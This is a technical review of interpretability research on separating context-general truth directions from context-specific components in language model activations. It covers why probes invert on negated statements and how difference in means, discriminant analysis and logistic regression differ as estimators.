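# Separating the context-general part of a concept direction from context-specific variation in language model activations

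## Concept directions, contexts and probes

A large language model converts text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, before it produces any output. Researchers can often recover facts about the text from these vectors, such as its sentiment or whether a sentence in it is true. For many concepts, a single direction in the vector space is enough, because examples with the concept lie further along it than examples without. Researchers call this a concept direction.

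A direction estimated from one kind of text usually mixes a general part with parts specific to that text. For example, part of a truth direction computed from sentences about cities may mark truth in sentences about anything, while the rest relates to cities, short affirmative sentences, or a quirk of the dataset. Separating the general part from the rest is a problem in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers have studied truth the most, but the same problem arises for concepts such as toxicity and grammatical number.

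Researchers want the general part mostly for practical reasons. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as detecting a model's falsehoods in any domain. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to the hardest case, questions whose answers human evaluators cannot check. Because these questions have no labels, a direction for them has to come from questions that people can check and still work on the ones they can't.

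### Activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, with each layer computing new vectors from the previous ones. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a ten-token sentence gives 320 activations to choose from.

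Most studies of truth read the activation at the final token. In these models, the computation at each position can use earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the final token's activation can depend on the whole sentence.

Experiments also support this choice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked LLaMA-2-13B to judge the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, swapped activations from that run into the Chicago run one at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the claim's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark took the second group to hold the claim's truth value. They used activations from the full stop rather than the last word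 because those at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that sentences ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or false.

### Directions and linear probes

The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions, is older than today's language models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) begin with word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman". The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. The survey's counterexamples include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts correspond to directions is nearly impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis becomes testable only once a researcher specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the dataset.

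Work on the board game Othello illustrates their warning about the definition of the concept. In a small model that other researchers had trained on the game, linear methods distinguished white from black stones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Relabelling the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99%.

The standard tool for finding a concept direction is the linear probe. This classifier scores an activation h by its dot product with a fixed direction w and compares the score with a threshold. Fitting a probe means choosing w and the threshold from labelled examples, and w usually comes from difference in means or logistic regression.

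Probes are often evaluated by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a truth probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every true sentence above every false one gets 1. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates the classes perfectly but in the reverse order.

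Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe could find a "truth direction" in any activations, since each activation has thousands of numbers and the datasets often have only a few hundred sentences. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. These probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements, while all four kinds scored 1.0 on the real model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether probes merely pick up on wording, using classifiers trained on short word sequences instead of activations. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these classifiers did little better than chance. In one test, a classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, where the published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99.

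None of this establishes that the model uses the direction to produce its output. According to Lee and colleagues, a probe can show that an activation contains information, but only intervening on the activation can show that later computation depends on that information.

### An additive model of contexts

A context is whatever varies besides the concept, such as the topic, sentence form, prompt template, task or dataset. Here is one fact about Paris in four contexts, with y = +1 for a true statement and y = −1 for a false one.

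| Context | Example | y |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statement | The city of Paris is in France. | +1 |
| Negated statement | The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 |
| Conjunction | The city of Paris is in France and the city of Rome is in Italy. | +1 |
| Statement inside a question | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. | +1 |

The first two sentences differ by one word and have opposite truth values. If some feature of the activation encodes the association between Paris and France, it correlates with truth in the first context and with falsehood in the second. This is one reason probes fitted to affirmative statements can fail on negated ones.

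A simple equation makes the mixture explicit. For an example with label y in context c, write the activation as

h = m_c + y(g + s_c) + r

Here m_c is the context mean, the average activation in context c. The vector g is the context-general component, the part of the concept's effect that is the same in every context. The vector s_c is the context-specific component, which varies between contexts and may reverse direction. The remainder r is everything else about the example, such as which city it mentions.

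Within one context, subtracting the average activation of the false examples from that of the true examples cancels the context mean. The remainder roughly averages out, leaving 2(g + s_c), so a single context gives only the sum g + s_c. More contexts help separate the two, but the split still needs a convention, because adding a vector to g and subtracting it from every s_c describes the same activations. The simplest convention is that the s_c average to zero over the contexts, which makes g the average of g + s_c.

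The split between g and s_c can depend heavily on the choice of contexts. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that the concept's effect, g + s_c, is (1, 2) in context A and (1, −2) in context B. With A alone, g is (1, 2) and the specific part is zero. With A and B together, g is the average, (1, 0), and the second coordinate is specific to each context. If we add a context C in which the effect is (−2, 0), the average becomes (0, 0), so no general component remains, even though the effects in A and B have not changed. No direction gives the right sign in all three contexts. A phrase like "the general truth direction" is therefore incomplete without the set of contexts over which the direction is general.

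The closest published version of this model comes from Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, who call contexts "environments" and study grammatical number, refusal of harmful requests and toxicity. For grammatical number, one environment has simple subjects ("The grandfather") and the other has subjects with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). They write the effect in environment j as v\* + γv_j, a shared vector of length one plus a specific vector of length γ, and prove that their training objective recovers both parts under certain conditions:

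- Every specific vector is perpendicular to the shared one and, with γ above 1, longer than it.
- Some set of weights that add up to 1, possibly including negative ones, makes the specific vectors cancel.
- The two labels are equally common, and the noise is Gaussian with the same spread in every direction.

Under these conditions, v\* must be the point closest to the origin on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that passes through all the environments' effects. With two environments, this point is the average of the effects. With more, it may not be the average because the cancelling weights can be unequal, so even defining "shared" involves a choice. Karlekar and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient for exact recovery and do not assume that real activations meet them.

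Even without those extra conditions, the additive model makes strong assumptions. The concept must take two values that push activations equally far in opposite directions, so m_c is the midpoint between the two class averages. This midpoint equals the average over a dataset only if true and false examples are equally common. The push must also be the same for every example within a context. Finally, the model assumes a strong form of linearity. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of "linear": a simple probe can recover the concept, adding a direction can steer the output, and the activation is a sum of directions. The additive model requires the third, which does not follow from a probe's success.

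A confound is a feature other than the concept that correlates with the label in the training data, and the equation has no separate term for it. To the extent that the correlation changes between contexts, the confound becomes part of s_c, along with any real difference in how the model encodes the concept there. If the correlation holds in every context, the confound becomes part of g, and averaging over those contexts will not remove it. For example, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" with their data, because all their statements are simple and uncontroversial.

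### Transfer

Transfer is how well a direction estimated on one dataset separates the classes in another, without refitting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes transfer over performance on data like the training data, because a probe can do well on such data by using a feature that correlates with truth there but isn't truth itself.

In the additive model, an example from context c gets the score w·m_c + y w·(g + s_c) + w·r. The middle term determines how well the probe works: the classes separate if w·(g + s_c) is large compared with the spread of w·r, the probe performs at chance if it is zero, and the probe ranks the classes in reverse if it is negative. When w·r is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the AUROC is Φ(√2 · w·(g + s_c)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives an AUROC of about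 0.92 when w·(g + s_c) equals σ and about 0.08 when it equals −σ.

The first term, w·m_c, shifts every score in a context by the same amount. This doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it can greatly reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. For example, a probe may rank the sentences of a new context perfectly and still classify all of them as true. Marks and Tegmark report accuracy, and they correct for this shift by centring their data, which means subtracting the mean activation. Centring requires no labels, only a reasonably balanced batch of text from the new context.

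Bao and colleagues say that a probe generalises if its AUROC on the new data exceeds 0.5. This is a weak criterion, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would meet it and still be useless as a detector.

### Statement truth and answer correctness

This literature uses "truth" for two different labels. One is statement truth, which is whether a sentence written by the researcher is true. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false whichever model reads it. Marks and Tegmark study only statement truth, and they state that "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense.

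Probes for answer correctness use text that the model itself writes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked models questions, let them answer freely, and labelled each answer by comparing it with the accepted one. The same question can therefore get opposite labels for two models. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used a similar set-up in which another language model judged the answers and the probe took the activation at the end of each answer as input.

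Another difference between the datasets is that Marks and Tegmark chose facts their models very likely had available, whereas a correctness dataset includes questions the model gets wrong, often because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A probe can therefore score well on a correctness dataset by detecting uncertainty about the question. Orgad and colleagues have evidence of this from trivia questions given to Mistral-7b-instruct. A probe at the end of the question reached an AUROC of 0.76, though it could not have been detecting the truth of the answer, because the model had not yet generated one. The AUROC was 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself ("Hartford", in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital), but only 0.71 at the end of the whole response.

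Studies of whether a statement is true are often compared directly with studies of whether a model's answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues present their failures of transfer between tasks as a challenge to the "universal truthfulness" of Marks and Tegmark, and Azizian and colleagues describe Marks and Tegmark's data as correct and incorrect answers, a description Marks and Tegmark had ruled out. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the two as truth of the input and truth of the output. A model could have completely different correctness directions for arithmetic and trivia and still have one direction that separates true statements from false ones in both. Finding out whether the two kinds of direction are related requires fitting a probe on statements and testing it on answers, as Bao and colleagues did.

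## Why a direction learned in one context fails in another

Research on this problem began with a classifier that worked on new topics but failed on statements with the word "not". Researchers later found an explanation that applies to any direction estimated in a single context.

### The failure on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because truth affects which words are likely to follow. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is more likely to mention a past misconception. To look for this record, they assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they built the statements from tables and made false ones by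 taking a value from the wrong row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which made it more flexible than a linear probe. Its input was the activation at a statement's final word. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not rely on patterns specific to the test topic. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. With LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

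These results suggested a representation of truth that didn't depend on topic. However, nearly all the statements were affirmative, so the test varied the topic but barely changed the sentence form. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) varied the form in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model, and added 10,000 statements about capitals. On held-out topics, its accuracy was between 69% and 97%. They then negated statements from two of the datasets, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and its label changed from true to false. The table gives the accuracies at the three layers they used.

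| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Scientific facts, negated, after training that included negated company statements | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated, after training that included negated facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

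When the training data contained no negated statements, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below 50%. About half of these statements were true, so an accuracy below 50% means the classifier labeled false statements "true" more often than it did true ones. A shift that raises or lowers every score equally can't cause this. The classifier's scores were still related to truth, but the relation had reversed.

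Adding negated statements on the other topic to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test statements, raised accuracy only to between 53% and 63%, possibly because the negated statements were so few. In the test on negated facts, the training data had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned some other feature that matches truth on the training data, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". But a classifier that detected "true and contains no negation" would call every negated statement false and score about 50%. An accuracy of 37% is below chance, so it requires a feature whose correlation with truth changes sign.

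They also found a different kind of failure when they rebuilt Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method without truth labels that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. CCS trains a probe on pairs, each containing a statement and its negation. The training objective favours two probabilities that add up to 1 and lie close to 0 and 1. The probes met this objective but were only 50 to 57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so they had learned to detect negation. Each pair contains exactly one negated statement, so detecting negation satisfies the objective as well as detecting truth does.

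### Two features, one of which reverses

Marks and Tegmark proposed an explanation for the reversal. Suppose a model linearly represents two features, f⁺ and f⁻, and a researcher has two datasets of true and false statements. Feature f⁺ correlates with truth in both datasets, while f⁻ correlates with truth in the first and with falsehood in the second.

For statements about cities and their negations, f⁺ might be truth and f⁻ might be what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", such as that between Paris and France. In the additive model, f⁺ contributes to the general component g, while f⁻ contributes a specific component that is +s for affirmative statements and −s for negated ones.

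Marks and Tegmark based this account on plots made with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels and finds the directions along which activations vary most. If f⁺ varies much more than f⁻, true and false statements should separate in the same direction in both datasets. If f⁻ varies much more, they should separate in opposite directions. If both vary a lot, the two datasets' directions of separation should be roughly at right angles.

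All three patterns appeared. For statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-two" and their counterparts with "smaller", the pattern depended on the size of the model:

- In LLaMA-2-7B, the activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared.
- In LLaMA-2-13B, the "larger" and "smaller" statements separated in opposite directions.
- In LLaMA-2-70B, they separated in the same direction.

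Here, f⁻ is plausibly whether the first number is larger, since that makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

Within LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for cities and their negations were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles at layer 12, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models, and later layers of the same model, represent more abstract features. The plots support the reversal more directly than they support calling f⁻ "close association", which is a guess because Marks and Tegmark did not measure association separately.

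Something similar may happen during training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. The model memorised individual associations within a few steps. Only much later did it separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. This is evidence for one way a truth feature could develop after an association feature, though only in a very simple setting.

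### When the reversing component wins

A short calculation shows when a direction will transfer. Let g have length G, and let s have length S and be at right angles to g. A statement's truth moves its activation by g + s in the first context and by g − s in the second. Difference in means, applied only to the first context, gives a direction proportional to g + s. Relative to the context mean, this direction raises the score of a true statement in the first context by

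(g + s)·(g + s) = G² + S²

and in the second context by

(g + s)·(g − s) = G² − S²

The probe transfers if G is greater than S, performs at chance if they are equal, and ranks examples from the second context in reverse order if S is greater. The second formula holds even if g and s are not at right angles, because the cross terms cancel.

Here are three cases. The AUROCs assume that the remainder r is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

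| (G, S) | Score change, first context | Score change, second context | AUROC, first context | AUROC, second context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | −3 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

The probe does equally well in the first context whether (G, S) is (1, 2) or (2, 1), but in the second context it is almost perfectly wrong with (1, 2) and almost perfectly right with (2, 1). More data from the first context would not help tell these cases apart, because performance there depends on G² + S², while transfer depends on G² − S². High accuracy within one dataset therefore doesn't show whether a direction will transfer or invert. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a real example, in which two probes had perfect accuracy on held-out data from one context but AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 in another.

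The calculation also explains the patterns in the plots. The cosine of the angle between g + s and g − s is (G² − S²)/(G² + S²). This is close to −1 when S is much larger than G, 0 when they are equal, and close to 1 when G is much larger.

Poulis and colleagues found the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they fitted probes at every layer to affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified held-out affirmative statements almost perfectly. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, and they transferred well only in the middle layers. Testing only on affirmative statements would have shown almost no difference between the probes at layers 7 and 20.

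*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) defines a general truth direction, t_G, and a polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, which reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each. At layer 7, t_G accounted for about 10% and t_P for about 38%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and t_G dominated in later layers. If these shares are roughly proportional to G² and S², layer 7 resembles the (1, 2) case and layer 12 the (1, 1) case.

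### Is the fault in the probe or the model?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation, arguing that the inconsistency is in the language model and that simple probes work when the model represents truth consistently. To test this, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

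This trend fits Marks and Tegmark's observation that the directions align in larger models. But a model can fail this test and still have a consistent truth direction. In the (1, 2) case, a probe trained on affirmative statements inverts on negated ones, yet a probe that used g alone would have an AUROC of 0.92 on both. The inversion depends on the researcher's choice to train only on affirmative statements, as well as on G and S, which are properties of the model. Bao and colleagues' test can show that G is large compared with S, but a failure doesn't show whether G is small or zero.

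Model size and depth also don't fully explain these failures. Levinstein and Herrmann found reversals near the end of a 33-billion-parameter model, where Marks and Tegmark's results for a smaller model might suggest alignment. The two studies used different generations of LLaMA and different statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also used a nonlinear classifier and read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop. None of these experiments shows which difference matters.

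### Text probability as the reversing feature

Another candidate for f⁻ is the probability of the text. Language models learn to predict text, so their activations could easily differ between probable and improbable sentences, and true sentences are often more probable than false ones.

Azaria and Mitchell argued that their classifier did more than track a sentence's probability, because that probability depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT-6.7b gives "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but their classifier scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. This is good evidence that the classifier was not relying on raw sentence probability, but weaker evidence against a subtler measure, such as how expected the last word is given the rest of the sentence.

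Within a dataset that uses a single template, that subtler measure is a serious rival to truth. Marks and Tegmark calculated the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives each statement:

| Dataset | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their English translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The sign changes because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could therefore be detecting probable text. If so, its predictions would invert on negated statements, as those of Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier did.

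To test this, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely", which varies probability without using factual statements. They had LLaMA-13B generate up to 100 tokens of text with no prompt, then ended each text with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to distinguish the two endings did well on some true/false datasets, including the Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate strongly. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially where the correlation was negative.

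So a direction for probable text does not work as a general truth direction. Given the correlations in the table, a single probe that accurately classifies both affirmative and negated statements also can't be relying on text probability alone, because it would get one of the two groups mostly wrong. A probe tested only on affirmative statements could still be relying on text probability alone.

The "likely" dataset covers only one kind of plausibility, the probability of a text's last token. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trains probes on Marks and Tegmark's factual statements and finds that the probes generalise well to other datasets, but warns that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

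Role-play may also introduce a reversing feature unrelated to negation. A model playing a conspiracy theorist makes false claims that fit the character's beliefs, so agreement with the speaker's beliefs may no longer correlate with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs. Many probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth does not correlate with such confounds.

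## Computing a direction: difference in means and logistic regression

The probes that failed on negated statements did so mainly because of their training data. But the choice of estimator, the rule for turning labelled activations into a direction, also matters, because different estimators can give very different directions from the same activations. Three common linear estimators are difference in means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression.

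### The three estimators

Difference in means is the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, minus the average activation of the false ones, μ⁻:

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

It has no settings to tune, and in the additive model it is approximately 2(g + s_c).

Linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936, corrects δ for the way activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, computed by subtracting from each activation the mean of its class and taking the covariance of the results. It therefore measures how activations vary among statements with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which these activations vary more.

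Logistic regression starts from the classification errors instead. It looks for the w and b that minimise the average over the training examples of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b)))

This loss is close to zero for an example far on the correct side of the threshold and grows steadily as an example moves further onto the wrong side. Any w that separates the training examples well therefore gives a low loss, even if it doesn't point along the effect of truth.

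### Why logistic regression tilts

Marks and Tegmark describe a case where logistic regression misses the truth direction even though nothing in the data is confounded with truth. Truth moves activations in one direction, and an unrelated feature, which varies among both true and false statements, moves them in another direction that isn't at right angles to the first. Logistic regression then tilts its direction away from the unrelated feature's, because this separates true statements from false ones better.

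An example with two-number activations makes the tilt concrete. Let

h = y(1, 0) + z(1, 1) + noise

where y is +1 for true and −1 for false, z is an unrelated feature such as the formality of the sentence, and the noise has variance 0.1 in each coordinate. Suppose that z is independent of y, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The average activation is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so difference in means points along (1, 0), the direction in which the activation changes with truth. The within-class covariance matrix has 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Multiplying δ by the inverse of this matrix gives a direction proportional to (1.1, −1), which is 42 degrees away from (1, 0).

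The tilted direction is the better classifier. The AUROCs here assume that z and the noise are normally distributed.

| Direction | Effect of truth on the score | Effect of one unit of z | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | ±1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Discriminant analysis, (1.1, −1) | ±1.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.999 |

The second coordinate measures z and contains no information about truth. Subtracting it from the first coordinate removes most of the variation that z causes there.

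### When logistic regression and discriminant analysis agree

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis when given unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The proof changes to coordinates in which the variation within each class is equal in every direction, so the best direction is the difference in means. Changing back to the original coordinates turns this direction into Σ⁻¹δ. In the example above, logistic regression with enough data would also find (1.1, −1).

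Real datasets are limited, and one of Marks and Tegmark's has only 354 statements. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse, and some direction will separate the two classes perfectly for almost any labeling of the examples. Logistic regression without a penalty then converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction may depend on only a few statements.

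The usual remedy is regularisation. For discriminant analysis, this means adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, a form of shrinkage. For logistic regression, it means adding a penalty on the squared length of w. In both cases, very strong regularisation turns the direction back towards difference in means. In discriminant analysis, this happens because the added term becomes much larger than Σ. In logistic regression, it happens because the penalty keeps w close to zero, where the loss falls fastest along δ. The direction logistic regression finds therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, so a comparison with difference in means partly depends on it too.

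### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists faced the same problem in brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish a pattern, which describes how a signal appears in the measurements, from a filter, the weights that best extract the signal from them (*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, 2013).

In their simplest example, one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The filter gives both electrodes weights of the same size, although the second records none of the signal. The pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears at each electrode, is (1, 0). A surgeon who used the filter to locate a brain function could operate in the wrong place.

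An uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. Discriminant analysis gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

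Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting a filter w into its pattern a:

a = Σ_h w / Var(w·h)

Here Σ_h is the covariance of the data from both classes together. Up to scale, each entry of the pattern is the covariance of that coordinate with the filter's score. Applied to the discriminant analysis filter, the formula recovers the difference in means. In the two-number example, Σ_h has rows (2.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and multiplying it by the filter (1.1, −1) gives (1.31, 0), which points along (1, 0).

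Given the same labels, difference in means therefore estimates how activations change between false and true statements, while discriminant analysis estimates how best to read the label from an activation. The general component g in the additive model is a pattern, but a probe that works in every context needs a filter that responds to g and ignores the context-specific components. The component g is itself such a filter only if it is orthogonal to them.

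### When the other feature correlates with truth

So far z has been independent of truth. Now suppose it is a confound, with an average of +0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, and a variance of 0.75 within each class, so that its total variance is still 1.

The class averages are now (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), so the difference in means points along (1.5, 0.5), which includes part of the confound. Discriminant analysis gives a direction proportional to (0.9, −0.7), which responds strongly to truth and only slightly to z. This method can separate truth from z because z also varies among statements with the same label.

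The difference matters in a new context where the correlation reverses. Let z average −1 for true statements and +1 for false ones, with the same variance within each class. The class averages are then (0, −1) for true and (0, 1) for false.

| Direction | Effect of one unit of z | AUROC, training context | AUROC, reversed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
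| Discriminant analysis, (0.9, −0.7) | 0.2 | >0.999 | 0.99 |
| Truth's own effect, (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Unlike discriminant analysis, difference in means gives inverted predictions in the new context. The last row shows that even the exact effect of truth, used as a probe, performs at chance there, because z cancels the effect of truth on the first coordinate. Finding the general component is therefore a different problem from building a classifier that works across contexts.

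Discriminant analysis loses its advantage if z never varies within a class. Suppose z is +0.5 for every true training statement and −0.5 for every false one. The within-class covariance then contains only noise with equal variance in both coordinates, so discriminant analysis gives the same direction as difference in means, (1.5, 0.5). If z is −1 for every true statement and +1 for every false one in the new context, both estimators have an AUROC of 0.08. Logistic regression cannot help either, because truth and z are perfectly correlated in the training data.

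Training on affirmative statements alone creates roughly this situation, where z is the association between a city and its country. Association hardly varies among statements with the same label, so an estimator has little variation it can use to separate association from the label.

The earlier calculation for a reversing component extends to discriminant analysis. If truth moves activations by g + s in the training context and by g − s in the new one, and Σ is the covariance of the remainder r in both, the direction Σ⁻¹(g + s) changes the score of a true statement in the new context by

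g·Σ⁻¹g − s·Σ⁻¹s

This replaces the G² − S² of difference in means. The outcome still depends on the lengths of g and s, but now relative to the noise in their directions. If noise is low along g and high along s, discriminant analysis can transfer where difference in means inverts. The reverse can happen if noise is high along g and low along s.

### Why difference in means is a safe choice for editing

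A direction can be used for classification or for steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations to change its output. Belrose, writing for EleutherAI, argues that difference in means gives the best worst-case result for such edits.

A researcher's truth labels may not match the concept the model computes, either because the labels contain human mistakes or because the model uses a related concept instead. Suppose the model computes its own version of the concept as a linear score β·h + α, where h is the activation and β is unknown. Adding au to the activation, where u is a unit vector, changes this score by a(β·u). If the researcher knew β, the best edit would be along β.

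Belrose assumes only that the model's score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant would, under a loss that is convex and falls as the score moves towards the correct label. The usual classification losses meet both conditions. These assumptions imply that β·δ is positive.

The proof is by contradiction. If β·δ were zero or negative, the average score of true statements would be no higher than that of false ones. Replacing each score with its class average can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this never lowers the scores of true statements or raises those of false ones. A constant predictor would therefore do at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption.

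So an edit along δ moves the model's score the right way, whichever admissible β the model uses. No other direction guarantees this, because if u has any component perpendicular to δ, some admissible β will make an edit along u move the score the wrong way. In the two-number example with independent z, a model might compute its truth score with β = (1, 2). A step along (1, 0) then raises the score, while a step along the better classifier, (1.1, −1), lowers it.

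The guarantee is weaker than "optimal" may suggest, because it covers only the sign of the change, and the worst-case size can be arbitrarily close to zero. It also depends on a linear readout and on the data used to compute δ, so it doesn't cover a new context where the difference in means has changed. The guarantee doesn't make the edit specific to truth either, and in the confounded example a step along (1.5, 0.5) also changes z. Marks and Tegmark found that difference in means usually changed outputs more than logistic regression did. Belrose's result doesn't explain why difference in means should also classify well in new contexts, and the post leaves that question for future work.

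### How much the estimators differ within a dataset

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared the estimators on hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported text. It used three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each and three datasets, one of questions that invite misconceptions and two of dialogues. The researchers supplied both the factual and the hallucinated responses rather than having the models write them. These are the average AUROCs on held-out examples from the same dataset.

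| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.834 |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| After removing the difference-in-means direction | 0.499 |

Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if two classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction. Removing the shift δ between the class averages makes the averages equal, so it reduces linear detection to chance for any concept. Lee, Seo and Lim conclude that δ dominates the signal partly because they observe this drop, but it would happen however many dimensions had been helping the probe.

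The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative. Discriminant analysis closes about 73% of it by accounting for the covariance within each class. As in the two-number example, dimensions where the class averages are equal can still improve a probe by cancelling noise. A small neural network came within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression in every condition, which is better evidence that a linear boundary is enough for these data.

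The best method also depends on the number of examples. With 200 or fewer, a method restricted to three dimensions, the first of which was the difference in means, outperformed logistic regression on the full activation. Logistic regression did better with 500 or more.

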